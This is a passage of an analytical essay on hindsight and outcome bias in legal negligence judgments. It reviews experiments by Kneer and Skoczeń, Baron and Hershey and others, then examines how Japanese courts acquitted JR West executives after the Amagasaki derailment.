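Wistrich and colleagues suggest that judges use rules of thumb for common situations. A judge who has heard many officers claim vaguely to have smelled drugs may habitually treat such claims as insufficient. Applying this rule does not require estimating how likely the police were to find something, so it gives the same answer whatever they found. If this is correct, judges should be more prone to hindsight bias when they assess negligence. Negligence is an open standard based on what a careful person would have done, which often depends on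 how probable the harm seemed. Few judges see enough derailments or nuclear accidents to develop a rule of thumb for them.

The same article also suggests that the prospect of an appeal may explain when judges ignore forbidden information. Across seven scenarios, the judges failed to ignore it in five, including the drug sentence, and succeeded in two. The other success involved a confession that the police had obtained after refusing a suspect's request for a lawyer. Nine of 51 judges who never saw the confession convicted the suspect, as did 11 of 53 who saw it and ruled it inadmissible. In both successes, a higher court would probably have reviewed a decision that relied on the forbidden information. In the five failures, an appeal was less likely to succeed or was impossible. The researchers say they would need more data to confirm this pattern.

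If the prospect of review makes judges careful, the Japanese trial judges had reason to be careful too, since the TEPCO case went through two appeals. But appeal judges also know about the disaster, so although they can check whether a lower court reasoned from the evidence available at the time, they have to do so in hindsight.

Hindsight may also be easier to resist when judging a search than when judging a disaster. The search showed that the officer had been right, and the officer's decision had not killed anyone, so the judges had no reason to want to punish the officer. We can therefore learn little from their success about the outcome bias that affected the insolvency professionals.

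### Whether expertise helps

Falk calls the evidence on expertise ambiguous. Some researchers have reported an "expertise effect", in which people with more prior knowledge of a subject show less hindsight bias about it. Others point to meta-analyses that found similar bias in experts and non-experts. Falk considers it certain only that experts are affected. The size of their bias is unclear and may vary by profession.

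Falk is just as sceptical of experiments that use students to draw conclusions about professionals, and compares this to studying how grandmasters think by watching people who play chess for fun. This criticism applies less to studies that tested professionals. Falk describes one in which 122 partners of the world's five largest accounting firms assessed a struggling company from three signs that it would survive and three that it would fail. Partners who were told that the company had later become insolvent weighed the signs differently from those who were not told, although they were supposed to judge its prospects as they stood before the insolvency.

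Falk's own evidence comes from chess writing. The grandmaster Mihai Suba complained that two reporters were so impressed by one of his wins that they marked his opponent's best move as a mistake and praised several of Suba's desperate ones. Falk argues that older chess books are full of such errors, and that the errors became obvious once computers stronger than any human could score every position. These are selected examples, not an experiment, but they suggest why experience may not cure the bias. Chess writers can now check their opinions against a computer, but a judge who overestimates how foreseeable an accident was has no similarly reliable check and may never discover the error. Wistrich and colleagues found no sign that more experienced judges responded differently to the outcome of the search.

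Recent work with other professionals is more encouraging, though far from conclusive. In *Hindsight Bias in Forensic Mental Health Novices and Experts*, Weber, Albrecht and colleagues asked 52 psychology students and 49 psychologists and psychiatrists to rate the risk that a man who had killed his mother would offend again after his release. Learning that he had later committed a violent offence significantly raised the students' ratings but not the experts'. However, only 14 experts rated him without knowing about the later offence, and 22 after learning of it, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate bias. The researchers also analysed students and experts separately, and a significant effect in only one group does not establish that the groups differ.

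Weber and colleagues cite earlier studies with conflicting results. In one, psychiatrists with special training in forensic risk assessment showed less hindsight bias than other psychiatrists. In another, experience made the bias stronger. These findings could both hold if practice helps when it teaches a specific method for the task, much as familiarity with drug searches may help judges. General seniority would then offer little protection in an unfamiliar kind of case.

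### From a questionnaire to a disaster trial

The experiments were far shorter and simpler than any trial. The case about the chief executive was about 400 words long, and the typical participant spent less than three minutes reading it and about 13 minutes on the whole survey. The judges in the Japanese cases had months of evidence, including documents written before the accidents, which could keep their attention on what people knew at the time. But extra time may not help by itself. Oeberst and Goeckenjan argue that hindsight bias arises from the careful search for causes, so it does not disappear when people think harder.

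Japanese judges also had to explain their verdicts in writing, whereas the judges who considered the search only had to choose between two answers. Having to give reasons may make a judge more careful, but the reasons may not reveal what decided the case. Rachlinski and Wistrich (2017), in *Judging the Judiciary by the Numbers*, describe Beebe's study of American trademark rulings. The judges wrote that they had considered a long list of factors, but only two predicted their decisions. When judges write that they avoided hindsight, this is therefore limited evidence that they did.

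A hypothetical case also puts little pressure on a judge. Wistrich and colleagues acknowledge that upholding a legal principle may be easier in an experiment than when it means letting a real defendant go free. Rachlinski and Wistrich, who reviewed the research, think it has probably focused too much on judges' failings and that no study gives a usable estimate of how many real cases such errors affect.

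None of the experiments described here involved a disaster with many deaths or a hazard as rare as an extreme tsunami. The insolvency professionals, for example, thought bankruptcy was about as likely as not before they knew what had happened. None of the experiments set out to test Japanese judges. The German experiment is the nearest substitute, since German and Japanese law both make foreseeability an element of criminal negligence. However, its participants were junior judges reading a short case.

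If Japanese judges share the hindsight bias found in Germany, it would have pushed them towards convicting the railway and nuclear executives. The experiments cannot show whether the judges who acquitted the executives resisted this bias, so the evidence has to come from the judgments themselves and from how other decision-makers assessed the same facts.

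## Why knowing the outcome changes the verdict, and what reduces the effect

The right remedy depends on why knowing about an accident makes a judge harsher. A reliable estimate of the risk should reduce hindsight bias but would do little about outcome bias.

*Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias* reports ten preregistered experiments, with 2,043 participants in total, in which Kneer and Skoczeń tried to find out how an outcome influences blame.

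### From a flood to blame

Five of the experiments used a story about Ms. Russel, a strawberry farmer whose seasonal workers live beside a river that flooded two years ago. Russel usually takes precautions against floods, but this year she expects no flood and spends the money on the workers' kitchens instead. In one version, the river stays low all season. In the other, torrential rain that nobody predicted floods the houses one night, and a worker and his two children die.

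In the first experiment, 169 Americans each read one version and answered six questions. They estimated the objective probability of a flood. They also said whether Russel had good reasons to believe that no flood would happen, which Kneer and Skoczeń used to measure the probability from her position. Then they rated whether Russel had been aware of a substantial risk (recklessness), whether she should have been aware of one (negligence), how blameworthy she was, and how much punishment she deserved.

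People who read about the deaths gave harsher answers to all six questions. The effect was largest for punishment (d = 1.18), followed by the probability judged from Russel's position (0.78), blame (0.70), the objective probability (0.66), negligence (0.61) and recklessness (0.33).

Kneer and Skoczeń examined how these answers were connected using mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. According to the analysis, the flood made the risk look greater from Russel's position, which made Russel seem more negligent and therefore more blameworthy. Once the analysis allowed for these steps, the flood had no significant direct effect on blame. However, about two-thirds of the flood's effect on punishment did not pass through either probability or negligence.

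The other five experiments repeated the series with a driver who tests a repaired car by speeding through an intersection on a usually deserted highway and either meets no one or injures another driver. The outcome affected blame through much the same path, and about three-quarters of its effect on punishment was direct.

Random assignment shows that the outcome changed people's answers, but not the order in which they reached them. As in the experiment with the German judges, some people may have decided on blame first and chosen their other ratings to match. The effect sizes are also hard to apply to trials because, unlike in the earlier experiments, both groups knew how the season had ended. Some of the gap may come from people who read about a quiet season and concluded that the risk had been low. The gap between the judgments of a court and of somebody deciding beforehand could therefore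 be smaller.

### Whether the shift is a mistake

Kneer and Skoczeń tested whether the higher estimates were a bias or whether people believe that a flood shows the risk was higher. They gave 84 people both versions side by side, with two farmers who differed only in their luck. The effects on probability and negligence became very small. Counting answers within five percentage points as equal, about 80% of people gave both farmers the same probability, and a similar share rated them equally negligent. In the story about the driver, 90% rated the lucky and unlucky drivers equally negligent. Kneer and Skoczeń conclude that most people do not believe the outcome should count, so when it changes their judgment of a single case, they are making a mistake by their own standards.

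This conclusion is too strong, because reasonable learning would produce the same pattern. Someone who reads about both farms and assumes they face the same danger should use both seasons to estimate the probability of a flood and give both farmers the same figure, while someone who reads only about the flood has reason to give a higher one. The side-by-side answers do show that most people would not call one farmer more careless than the other just because of that year's weather.

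Fischhoff's experiments provide better evidence of error. Participants who knew the outcome had to guess the estimates of people who did not. As Baron and Hershey point out, the two groups had the same information apart from the outcome. The correct answer was what the second group had actually estimated, and on average the guesses were too high.

### Harsher ratings at the same odds

Baron and Hershey tested whether the outcome changes people's verdict on a decision even when it doesn't change their estimate of the probability. In their first experiment, 20 students rated medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician decides to operate on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. The operation would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from it. The students rated the decision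 0.85 on average when told that the man survived and −0.05 when told that he died.

Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students whether the outcome ought to affect their ratings. Seven said no, but their ratings showed the bias. Four students said they had not taken the outcome into account, but their ratings showed that all four had.

A physician might know something that the story leaves out, so another experiment used gambles on a fair roulette wheel, where the result of one spin is no evidence of the odds or of how well the gambler reasoned. In one gamble, a man turned down a certain $200 for an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated his choice 7.5 on average when he won and −6.5 when he lost.

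Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case with 692 people, each of whom read only one ending. The effect size (d) was between 0.77 and 1.1, and it was 0.64 even among people who said that outcomes should not count. The effects in the original study were smaller, perhaps because the students in it rated both endings and many remembered their earlier answers.

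Baron and Hershey suggest that a bad outcome draws attention to the arguments against a decision. When a patient dies in surgery, people think of the risk of death, and they keep thinking of it when they try to judge the decision afresh. Baron and Hershey found signs of this in ratings of physicians' decisions to operate, but not in ratings of patients' decisions, so it can be only part of the explanation.

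These results seem to conflict with the finding that blame depends almost entirely on estimated probability. But when Kneer and Skoczeń told participants that an expert had put the chance of a flood at 5%, the deaths still increased blame (d = 0.38). *Looking back on the London Olympics*, by Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch, also reports that outcome bias and hindsight bias affect evaluations of decisions independently. This fits the results for the insolvency professionals, who barely changed their estimate of the risk but thought much worse of the rescue plan.

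### Moral luck

Some philosophers think that outcomes may properly affect blame. Two otherwise conscientious drivers forget to have their brakes checked, and both cars' brakes fail, but only one driver finds a child in the road. If it is correct to judge the driver who hits the child more severely, this is a case of moral luck, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) defines as correctly judging people for something that depends significantly on factors beyond their control. Moral luck conflicts with the Control Principle, which holds that people can be morally judged only to the extent that what they are judged for depends on factors within their control. Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel made this problem famous in the 1970s.

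Hartman argues in *In Defense of Moral Luck* that luck in results can partly determine how blameworthy a person is. Others hold that a driver who has the bad luck to kill someone is responsible for more than a lucky driver, but is no more blameworthy. Kneer and Skoczeń think there is little left to explain, because most people blame the lucky and unlucky person equally when they see both cases. But about a quarter of their participants did not, and a survey cannot be used to determine how much blame anyone deserves.

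The law often takes results into account. The United States generally punishes murder more severely than attempted murder, although the Model Penal Code, a proposed criminal code for American states, recommends punishing at least some attempts as severely as the completed crimes. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart asked why someone equally dangerous and wicked should be punished less for accidentally failing to cause harm. About half of Kneer and Skoczeń's participants seem to have felt differently, since they wanted unequal punishment even when they compared the two cases directly.

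Under Japanese law, an executive who carelessly ignores a tsunami risk is not guilty of professional negligence if the tsunami never comes. Whether or not this rule is fair, it gives a court no reason to think that the executive could have foreseen more when the tsunami does come. Both drivers in the example were careless before either encountered a child. Someone who believes in moral luck can blame one of them more for the result, but must still establish carelessness from what the driver did beforehand.

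### What a disaster reveals about the risk

Even a perfectly rational court should sometimes raise its estimate of a risk sharply after a disaster. Suppose experts disagree about a natural hazard near a factory. The evidence justifies 90% confidence that the hazard's yearly chance of striking is 1 in 100,000, and 10% confidence that it is 1 in 1,000. The hazard then strikes within 40 years.

If the annual risk is 1 in 100,000, the probability of at least one strike in 40 years is about 0.04%. If the risk is 1 in 1,000, the probability is 1 − 0.999⁴⁰, or about 3.9%. The strike was therefore about 98 times as likely if the higher figure was correct. The prior odds of the higher figure were 1 to 9, so the new odds are about 98 to 9. Its probability rises from 10% to about 92%.

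The size of this change depends on how uncertain people were beforehand. If the evidence had justified only 1% confidence in the higher figure, the same strike would raise that confidence to about 50%.

A 92% probability that the hazard was 1 in 1,000 does not show that anyone could have known this before the strike. For example, suppose an ordinary geological survey would find traces of a 1 in 1,000 hazard one time in five, and the smaller hazard leaves no traces. Before examining the site, a court should then put the chance that a survey would have revealed the danger at one-fifth of 92%, or about 18%. The court could be nearly certain that the risk was high and still have to acquit if the case depended on that survey.

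The same example also limits what the defence can argue. Before the strike, the evidence justified a 10% belief in the higher figure, and most of the danger came from that possibility. Averaged over both figures, the yearly chance was about 1 in 9,200, nearly 11 times the figure that the experts thought most likely. A factory owner who planned for 1 in 100,000 because most experts favoured it would have underestimated the risk, and a court can say so without hindsight. Whether 1 in 9,200 was high enough to require a precaution depends on the harm and the cost of preventing it.

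### Remedies tested in experiments

Kamin and Rachlinski warned mock jurors about hindsight bias, but the warning failed. In the earlier attempts they review, researchers urged people to try harder, paid them for unbiased answers or told them about the bias, and none of these methods worked.

Hindsight bias is difficult to undo because people who learn an outcome automatically draw further conclusions from it (Rachlinski, 2000, *Heuristics and Biases in the Courts*). Someone who reads that the British defeated the Gurkhas may conclude that better weapons matter more in colonial wars than knowledge of the terrain. Even if they manage to set the British victory aside, they still hold the new belief about weapons, which makes a British victory seem likely.

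Courts may not allow an expert to explain hindsight bias to the jury. Stetson University's *Im not a doctor but Im here to help* (2025) describes a negligence case against a hospital in which the court refused such testimony. Idaho's rules require expert testimony to offer specialised knowledge that would help the jury, and the court held that this testimony did not. Warnings about the bias have worked poorly, so the testimony might not have changed much.

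Kneer and Skoczeń tested three other remedies. In the flood story, the outcome had the following effects on people's answers, measured by d:

| Remedy | Objective probability | Negligence | Blame | Punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (first experiment) | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 1.18 |
| Estimating the risk before learning the outcome | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| Reading both possible endings | not significant | not significant | 0.48 | 0.44 |
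| Hearing an expert's figure of 5% | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.28 (not significant) | 0.38 | 0.63 |

Asking people to estimate the risk before they learned the outcome did not significantly reduce any of the effects in the flood story. When Kneer and Skoczeń combined both stories, asking first significantly reduced the effects on punishment and on the probability people estimated from the defendant's position, but not those on negligence or blame. The method would also be hard to use after a famous disaster, because judges would already have heard the news.

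Describing an alternative ending was more effective. Some participants read about two possible endings, a flood and a quiet season, before learning which had happened. Across the two stories, this significantly reduced the outcome's effects on judgments of probability, negligence, blame and punishment. In Kamin and Rachlinski's study, the judge had advised jurors to consider alternatives, without success, but the jurors had to imagine these on their own. Other researchers have reduced the bias by having people explain in detail how events could have turned out differently, or draw diagrams of the possibilities. Rachlinski doubts that such exercises suit a courtroom.

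A defence lawyer could achieve something similar by describing comparable places where the same decision led to no accident. Gordon lists bringing more incidents into the analysis as one possible correction. The comparison would have to be fair, because a hundred safe sites prove little if the accident site had a known danger that the others lacked.

The expert's figure had the strongest effect on risk estimates and negligence judgments. Giving participants the probability directly made the difference in negligence judgments much smaller, which supports the path that the mediation analysis suggested. The experiment had only 169 participants, so it could have missed a small effect on negligence judgments. More than half the participants still put the chance of a flood above 5%, so many had not fully accepted the figure.

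In the experiment, nobody challenged the expert. After a real disaster, experts often dispute the probability, and hindsight may also bias an expert who calculates it after the event. A written estimate from before the accident avoids this bias. Kneer and Skoczeń urge caution because the expert's figure was so influential, and suggest that such evidence should reflect the scientific consensus.

The most reliable remedy is to ask people who do not know the outcome to judge the risk. In Kamin and Rachlinski's flood case, about three-quarters of the foresight group thought the precaution unnecessary, while a majority of the hindsight group found the city negligent for going without it. Gordon describes an exercise in which Israeli intelligence cadets read disguised versions of the reports available before the surprise attack that began the Yom Kippur War in October 1973. The cadets fail to predict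 the war year after year. Gordon heard about this from former members of the intelligence corps and gives no figures, so this evidence is anecdotal.

A court could commission a similar test by giving a disguised file to engineers from another country. The difficulty would be choosing the documents, because whoever compiles the file knows what happened and may include too many of the reports that turned out to be important. If a company's executives saw three warnings among 3,000 pages, a 20-page file containing all three would make the danger look much more obvious than it was.

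Some scholars have proposed splitting the trial instead, so that a jury decides whether the defendant was negligent before it hears about the harm. Kamin and Rachlinski cite studies suggesting that split trials may lead juries to find less liability. But courts usually split a trial to postpone the question of damages, and hiding the accident itself would be unprecedented. Postponing that question might do little to reduce hindsight bias, since the amount of damage made almost no difference to the mock jurors' judgments in the railroad case.

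### How the law works around the bias

In an earlier article, *A Positive Psychological Theory of Judging in Hindsight* (1998), Rachlinski argued that the law already reflects an understanding of the bias. In the later work, Rachlinski compares this to how civil engineers, who cannot calculate precisely how much support a building needs, multiply their estimate by a safety factor of between three and eight. Similarly, if judges and juries cannot assess a risk as it appeared before the accident, the law can make verdicts depend less on their ability to do so.

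One way to reduce hindsight bias is to apply a standard that existed before the accident. American courts treat compliance with an industry custom or a safety regulation as evidence that a defendant was not negligent, and they do not hold doctors liable for treatment that followed prevailing medical practice. Industries and regulators set these standards without knowing about the accident, so the court does not have to work out afresh how dangerous the situation looked. Custom and regulation also played a part in the Japanese judgments. But a whole industry can neglect the same rare hazard, and each company can then defend itself by pointing to the others.

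The law can also require more than ordinary carelessness for liability. American company directors are not liable for business decisions that were merely negligent, partly because courts worry about judging those decisions in hindsight. Some scholars have suggested raising the standard of proof for the same reason. Rachlinski objects that this would offset the effect of the bias without reducing the bias itself, and could correct for too little or too much of it.

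When the case against a defendant is weak, a high standard of proof usually protects them from the effects of hindsight bias, but it does not remove the bias. Suppose hindsight doubles the odds a judge gives to the claim that a defendant was negligent. A claim that would have seemed 40% likely now seems 57% likely. That is enough for a civil court that asks whether negligence is more likely than not, but far too low for a criminal court that requires, say, 95%. The criminal court would still make a mistake in a stronger case, where doubling the odds raises the probability from 92% to 96%.

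Courts can also exclude some of the evidence that hindsight produces. If a company builds a sea wall after a flood, a jury may take this as an admission that the company should have built it earlier, even if only the flood revealed the danger. Federal Rule of Evidence 407 prohibits plaintiffs in American federal courts from using such repairs to show that the defendant was to blame. Chao explains in *Rethinking Evidence of Subsequent Remedial Measures* that lawyers often get around the rule by offering the evidence for another purpose, such as proving that the repair was feasible, in the hope that the jury will use it to find fault anyway.

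Excluding evidence of repairs sometimes removes information about the past. Wittlin notes that a repair may indicate that the company already knew it was necessary. The rule is also less useful when a judge decides the facts, because the judge usually has to see the evidence to decide whether to exclude it.

Rachlinski accepts that courts may overreact to hindsight bias. If the bias is small, excluding relevant evidence could do more harm than the bias. Judges can also use the bias as an excuse to dismiss claims from plaintiffs they dislike, such as investors who sue over securities fraud.

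Courts have not adapted to hindsight bias everywhere. Rachlinski treats the law on trustees' investments as a case in which they fell prey to it. In eighteenth-century England, trustees who managed money for others were safe from liability if they bought from a legally approved list, which contained only government bonds. If they bought anything else and it lost money, they had to make up the loss. Trustees therefore tended to choose safe investments with low returns, even when a sensible investor would have taken more risk.

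American courts have done more to guard against biases like hindsight in the kinds of cases that juries usually decide. Rachlinski attributes this to people noticing biases more easily in others than in themselves. Judges who make rules for juries can see how hindsight might mislead the jurors, but judges who also decide the facts are less likely to suspect their own reasoning. In the Japanese disaster trials, professional judges decided the facts, so they had to recognise this danger in their own reasoning.

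## The JR West judgments: one curve among 2,000

The courts judging the JR West executives had to work out how dangerous a curve at Amagasaki had seemed before a train derailed on it. JR West opened the curve in December 1996, as part of work to let trains from the Fukuchiyama Line run through to a new underground line in Osaka. It replaced a curve with a radius of 600 m and a speed limit of 95 km/h. The new curve had a radius of 304 m and a limit of 70 km/h, and it came after more than 4 km of almost straight track with a limit of 120 km/h. The train in the accident would have overturned on the curve at roughly 105 to 110 km/h, so a driver who obeyed the limit on the straight but failed to brake for the curve could overturn it.

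An automatic train stop (ATS) could have prevented the accident. Japan's national railway installed ATS across the country in the 1960s to stop trains from running past red signals, and later versions could also check a train's speed before a curve. The Kobe District Court (2012), in its judgment on Yamazaki, found that such a device would have slowed the train in time and would have cost between 800,000 and 1.2 million yen to fit at this curve. JR West was installing these devices along the line when the accident happened, and started using them two months later.

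### The case against the safety director

Prosecutors alleged that Yamazaki was negligent between December 1996 and June 1998, when he left the company for some years. They argued that he should have singled out this curve from all the others on the network and told his staff to fit ATS there. They asked for a three-year sentence.

The prosecutors relied on four main facts. JR West had almost halved the radius of the curve, which was very unusual. On busy lines, the company had been fitting ATS to curves with a radius under 450 m, and the new radius was well below that. Trains had derailed on curves elsewhere after entering them too fast. A new timetable in March 1997 raised the number of rapid trains towards Amagasaki from 34 to 94 a day, which the prosecutors said would encourage drivers to make up for delays by speeding.

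The court examined how much Yamazaki could have inferred from each fact at the time. The change in radius was rare, but the company's Osaka division alone had 80 main-line curves between stations that were at least as tight as the resulting curve.

The 450 m rule was also a weaker warning than it seems. JR West applied it only on lines where it had decided to install the newer ATS, and it had not yet made that decision for the Fukuchiyama Line. The rule was a poor guide to which curves were dangerous. By June 1998 the company had fitted ATS to 65 curves. According to the test that the transport ministry introduced after the accident, a train could have entered any of them at its normal approach speed without a risk of overturning.

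The national railway and its successors had recorded six derailments caused by speeding on curves since 1961. Five happened on downhill stretches of quiet lines, and the vehicles that overturned were locomotives or freight wagons, which generally tip over more easily than passenger carriages. In the other, a passenger train came off the inside of an uphill curve. The latest of the six happened in Hokkaido on 4 December 1996, when a drowsy driver took a freight train into a curve at about 118 km/h, where the limit was 60.

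Three weeks later, Yamazaki attended a meeting where a handout listed the Hokkaido derailment among accidents that the newer ATS could have prevented. The handout was meant to compare two types of ATS and did not discuss where to install them, though after 2005 it looks like a clear warning. The court also found that no railway in Japan, including the company that owned the track where the Hokkaido accident happened, had fitted speed-checking ATS to a curve because of that accident.

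The court's treatment of the timetable is a good example of ex ante judgment. By 2005 the schedule of the train that derailed had no spare time, and rapid trains quite often reached almost 120 km/h before the curve. But JR West had removed the spare time only after Yamazaki left. The 1997 timetable gave the fastest rapid trains nearly two minutes more than the year before, so they needed to reach only about 100 km/h before the curve. At that speed, a train would probably have stayed upright even if its driver had forgotten to brake.

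The Kobe judges also wrote that "from the viewpoint after this accident", JR West's safety measures on curves fell short of what people could expect from one of Japan's leading railways. However, they said that the trial was about whether Yamazaki had breached a criminal duty in 1996–98, not about such an "after-the-fact evaluation". They accepted that people could criticise his lack of foresight, but did not consider it a crime.

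These remarks show that the judges were aware of hindsight bias, but not that they overcame it. They criticised the company but still acquitted Yamazaki, so hindsight seems to have affected their opinions more than their ruling, as it did with the American judges in the police-search experiments.

The prosecutors weakened their case by changing it. They first claimed that Yamazaki had known this curve was dangerous, but nobody had ever warned him about it. In their closing argument, they said it was enough that he could have foreseen that a driver might some day, for whatever reason, enter the curve fast enough to overturn. The judges agreed that he could have foreseen this, but thought such foresight was little more than a vague unease and could not oblige him to single out one curve. The prosecutors did not appeal.

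### The case against the three presidents

The designated lawyers used mostly the same facts against the three presidents who led JR West from 1992 to 2006. They argued that each president should have told the head of railway operations to fit ATS at the curve. They said the first should have done so when JR West introduced the curve and the new timetable, and the second soon after taking office in April 1997. The third should have made this curve a priority in September 2003, when the company approved ATS for the line, or by the timetable change that December.

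The Kobe District Court found in September 2013 that the presidents could not have foreseen the accident specifically enough, and the Osaka High Court agreed in March 2015 (Okabe 2018, *福知山線列車脱線転覆事故最高裁決定*).

The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the acquittals in June 2017. It relied on facts from before the accident, though it did not use the word "hindsight". No law required ATS on curves. Only three of the JR companies, including JR West, and 13 of 113 private railways had installed it on any curves. JR West had more than 2,000 curves with a radius of 300 m or less, and nobody in the company seems to have thought that this one was more dangerous than the others. The presidents had left ATS to the head of railway operations and rarely saw information about individual curves. The court concluded that they could not have recognised this curve as especially dangerous.

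By December 2003 the timetable had little spare time left, so trains were approaching the curve faster than in 1997. The third president therefore could not rely on the slower speeds that had helped Yamazaki. The court's reasons do not discuss the increase in speed, and Justice Onuki's separate opinion mentions only the greater number of trains. The third president's best defence was that he knew too little about the curve, not that it was still as safe as in 1997.

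### Whether anyone could have found the curve

The Supreme Court also pointed out that no railway had been using the rollover index, the measure now used to identify this curve as dangerous. The index, based on a formula the engineer Kunieda published in 1972, estimates the share of the load on a train's inner wheels that centrifugal force, swaying and wind remove in a curve. At a value of 1, the inner wheels carry no weight and the train starts to tip over. After the accident, the ministry told railways to calculate the index for trains that enter a curve without slowing down, and to install ATS wherever it reached 0.9, a threshold the Amagasaki curve exceeded with a value of 1.33.

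The formula had existed for 33 years when the train derailed, but railways began using it to choose curves for ATS only afterwards. The behaviour of other railways is good evidence that this use was not obvious before the accident, though in hindsight it is easy to assume that an available tool was an obvious one to use. Their engineers were a kind of natural foresight group, because they were responsible for similar curves and did not know that a train would overturn on one of them. After the accident, the other five JR passenger companies reported about 150 curves that scored at least 0.9 and needed ATS. If JR West was careless not to look for such curves, the same criticism applies to most of the large railways in Japan.

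They may all have been careless, which is a limit of the deference to custom that Rachlinski describes. But evidence from drivers also supports the acquittal. The Kobe court heard from drivers who had worked on the line in 1996–98, some of them called by the prosecution, and none testified that the curve had made them fear a derailment. Hindsight bias would have made them more likely to remember such a fear, although current employees might have been reluctant to criticise JR West.

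The prosecutors had a better argument that did not require the formula. They said anyone could see the danger from the drop in the speed limit, from 120 km/h on the straight to 70 km/h on the curve. When the accident happened, JR West had only three other curves without ATS where the limit fell by 50 km/h or more. Inspecting those three and the accident curve would have been far easier than inspecting 2,000.

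Other railways had started to use such rules. The Hokuetsu Express, which opened a very fast line in March 1997, fitted ATS on curves where trains had to slow by about 20 km/h or more. JR Central, which runs the neighbouring network, set the threshold at 40 km/h and began using the devices in February 1998. On JR West's planning charts, trains started to brake for the Amagasaki curve from about 115 km/h, so the curve would have met both thresholds.

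The Kobe court replied that Yamazaki did not know about these rules and that they were not good at finding dangerous curves. All five curves that met JR Central's threshold, and eight of the ten that met Hokuetsu's, later turned out to pose no risk of trains overturning. This second argument is weak, because a rule that gives many false alarms can still be worth using if each alarm is easy to check. The court's argument about Yamazaki's knowledge was stronger, since JR Central's devices came into use only four months before he left. By 2003 the rule was over five years old, which would have made it harder to excuse JR West for ignoring it, but the prosecution would still have had to show why a president should have known about it.

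Even this argument may depend partly on hindsight. Before the accident, an engineer could have ranked curves by radius, slope, traffic, past incidents or the drop in speed. The drop in speed seems the natural choice because we now know it would have pointed to the curve where the train derailed.

### The risk on the whole network

It is a hindsight error to blame the presidents for failing to pick the one curve where a train would later derail. But a company can recognise that an accident is fairly likely somewhere without knowing where.

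Suppose, using invented numbers, that each of 2,000 curves has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of a speeding train overturning on it. Over eight years, roughly the time between the opening of the curve and the derailment, the chance of an accident at any particular curve is about 0.008%. The chance of at least one accident somewhere on the network is 1 − 0.99999¹⁶⁰⁰⁰, or about 15%. A manager could therefore be correct that no particular curve was likely to be the site of a disaster, even though the network as a whole had a substantial chance of one.

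A clean safety record would not have ruled this out. JR West had existed for 18 years when the train derailed. With these numbers, the network's annual risk is about 2%, so it would have had roughly a 70% chance of going that long without such an accident.

A precaution also costs much more across a whole network than at one curve. At the Kobe court's figures for the Amagasaki curve, equipping 2,000 curves would have cost between 1.6 and 2.4 billion yen. The actual cost might have been higher, because trains on the Fukuchiyama Line already carried the onboard equipment and trains elsewhere may not have. Still, in 1997 JR West approved a 7.2 billion yen ATS project on its busiest main lines, with less than 10 million yen of that for devices for curves. After the accident, it fitted ATS to 1,292 curves.

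The invented numbers imply an average of 0.16 such accidents in eight years. If each killed 100 people, ATS on every curve would save about 16 lives at a cost of 100 to 150 million yen each. Many people would think that worth paying, but it does not follow that executives who did not pay it should go to prison, especially if nobody had calculated the risk.

The designated lawyers had argued that the presidents needed to know only that a train would derail if its driver greatly exceeded the speed limit. In the separate opinion, Onuki accepted that drivers sometimes fail to brake for curves and that a train could overturn as a result. But if knowing this were enough, Onuki reasoned, the presidents would have had to install ATS on a large number of curves at once. Onuki thought it excessive to enforce such a duty with criminal penalties when no law required ATS on curves and most railways had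 not installed it there.

This is an argument about how much criminal law should demand, and it could be right even if the total risk was large. But Onuki did not estimate that risk or compare it with the cost of the devices, so the opinion does not show that equipping many curves would have been unreasonable as a safety policy.

JR West also had options between equipping one curve and equipping 2,000. After the accident, it added ATS to 24 other curves because they scored at least 0.9 on the rollover index, and a broader test in 2006 identified another 64. At the cost estimated for Amagasaki, the company could have equipped the Amagasaki curve and the first 24 others for 20 to 30 million yen, but it would first have had to search for them.

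### The comparison with fires

Okabe traces the designated lawyers' argument to two cases about hotel fires, at the Hotel New Japan and the Kawaji Prince Hotel. In both cases, the Supreme Court held that managers could easily foresee deaths "once a fire breaks out", even though they could not know when or where one would start. The lawyers applied the same reasoning to a speeding driver.

Onuki thought the comparison failed because fire-safety laws require specific precautions on the assumption that fires will happen. The managers in those cases knew that their buildings lacked these precautions and did nothing. At the Hotel New Japan, for example, the president knew that the ninth and tenth floors had neither sprinklers nor the fire barriers that the law allowed as a substitute. The Kobe court had rejected the same comparison in Yamazaki's trial, noting that the fire authorities had repeatedly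 told the hotel to improve.

This distinction works well for the Hotel New Japan but not for every fire. Okabe points out that in a 1990 case about a fire in the Sennichi Building, which housed a department store, the Supreme Court described a duty to take every possible measure whether or not a law required it. The absence of a law on ATS therefore cannot be a complete defence. Okabe suggests that the cases also differ because a hotel manager has to make one building safe, while the presidents would have had to deal with thousands of curves.

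Okabe reads the 2017 decision as making the duty proportional to foreseeability. If the presidents' foreseeability was worth 20 points, a court could impose a duty worth 20 points, but not 60. Okabe thinks that JR West had already met the lighter duty by installing ATS line by line. But the Kobe court's findings make this doubtful. Most of the curves that JR West equipped before the accident posed no risk of overturning at normal approach speeds, while some of the most dangerous ones had no protection. Even a light duty might include checking that the programme covered the dangerous curves.

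### A duty to look for danger

In *脱線転覆事故における安全対策責任者の過失*, the legal scholar Funayama (2012) criticised Yamazaki's acquittal and argued that the prosecutors had described the wrong duty. In Funayama's view, Yamazaki, as the manager in charge of safety, should have had his staff search the network for dangerous places and install ATS where they found them. This duty did not depend on his foreseeing an accident at Amagasaki. Nor was it an excuse that nobody had reported the curve to him, because he should have created a system that produced such reports. Funayama also argued that a duty to act can come from a statute or from a contract, including a railway's contract to carry its passengers safely.

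This avoids the hindsight error of picking out one curve, because a court doesn't need to know where the train derailed to judge whether a manager organised a reasonable search. But the prosecution would still have to prove that the search would have identified this curve as dangerous. On the day of the accident, JR West announced that the train would have had to reach 133 km/h to overturn. That figure was far too high because the calculation ignored swaying and assumed empty carriages. If staff had made the same mistake in 1997, they would have concluded that a train could safely enter the curve at 120 km/h. A more careful study using Kunieda's formula would probably have identified the danger, but a criminal court could reasonably doubt which study the company would have carried out.

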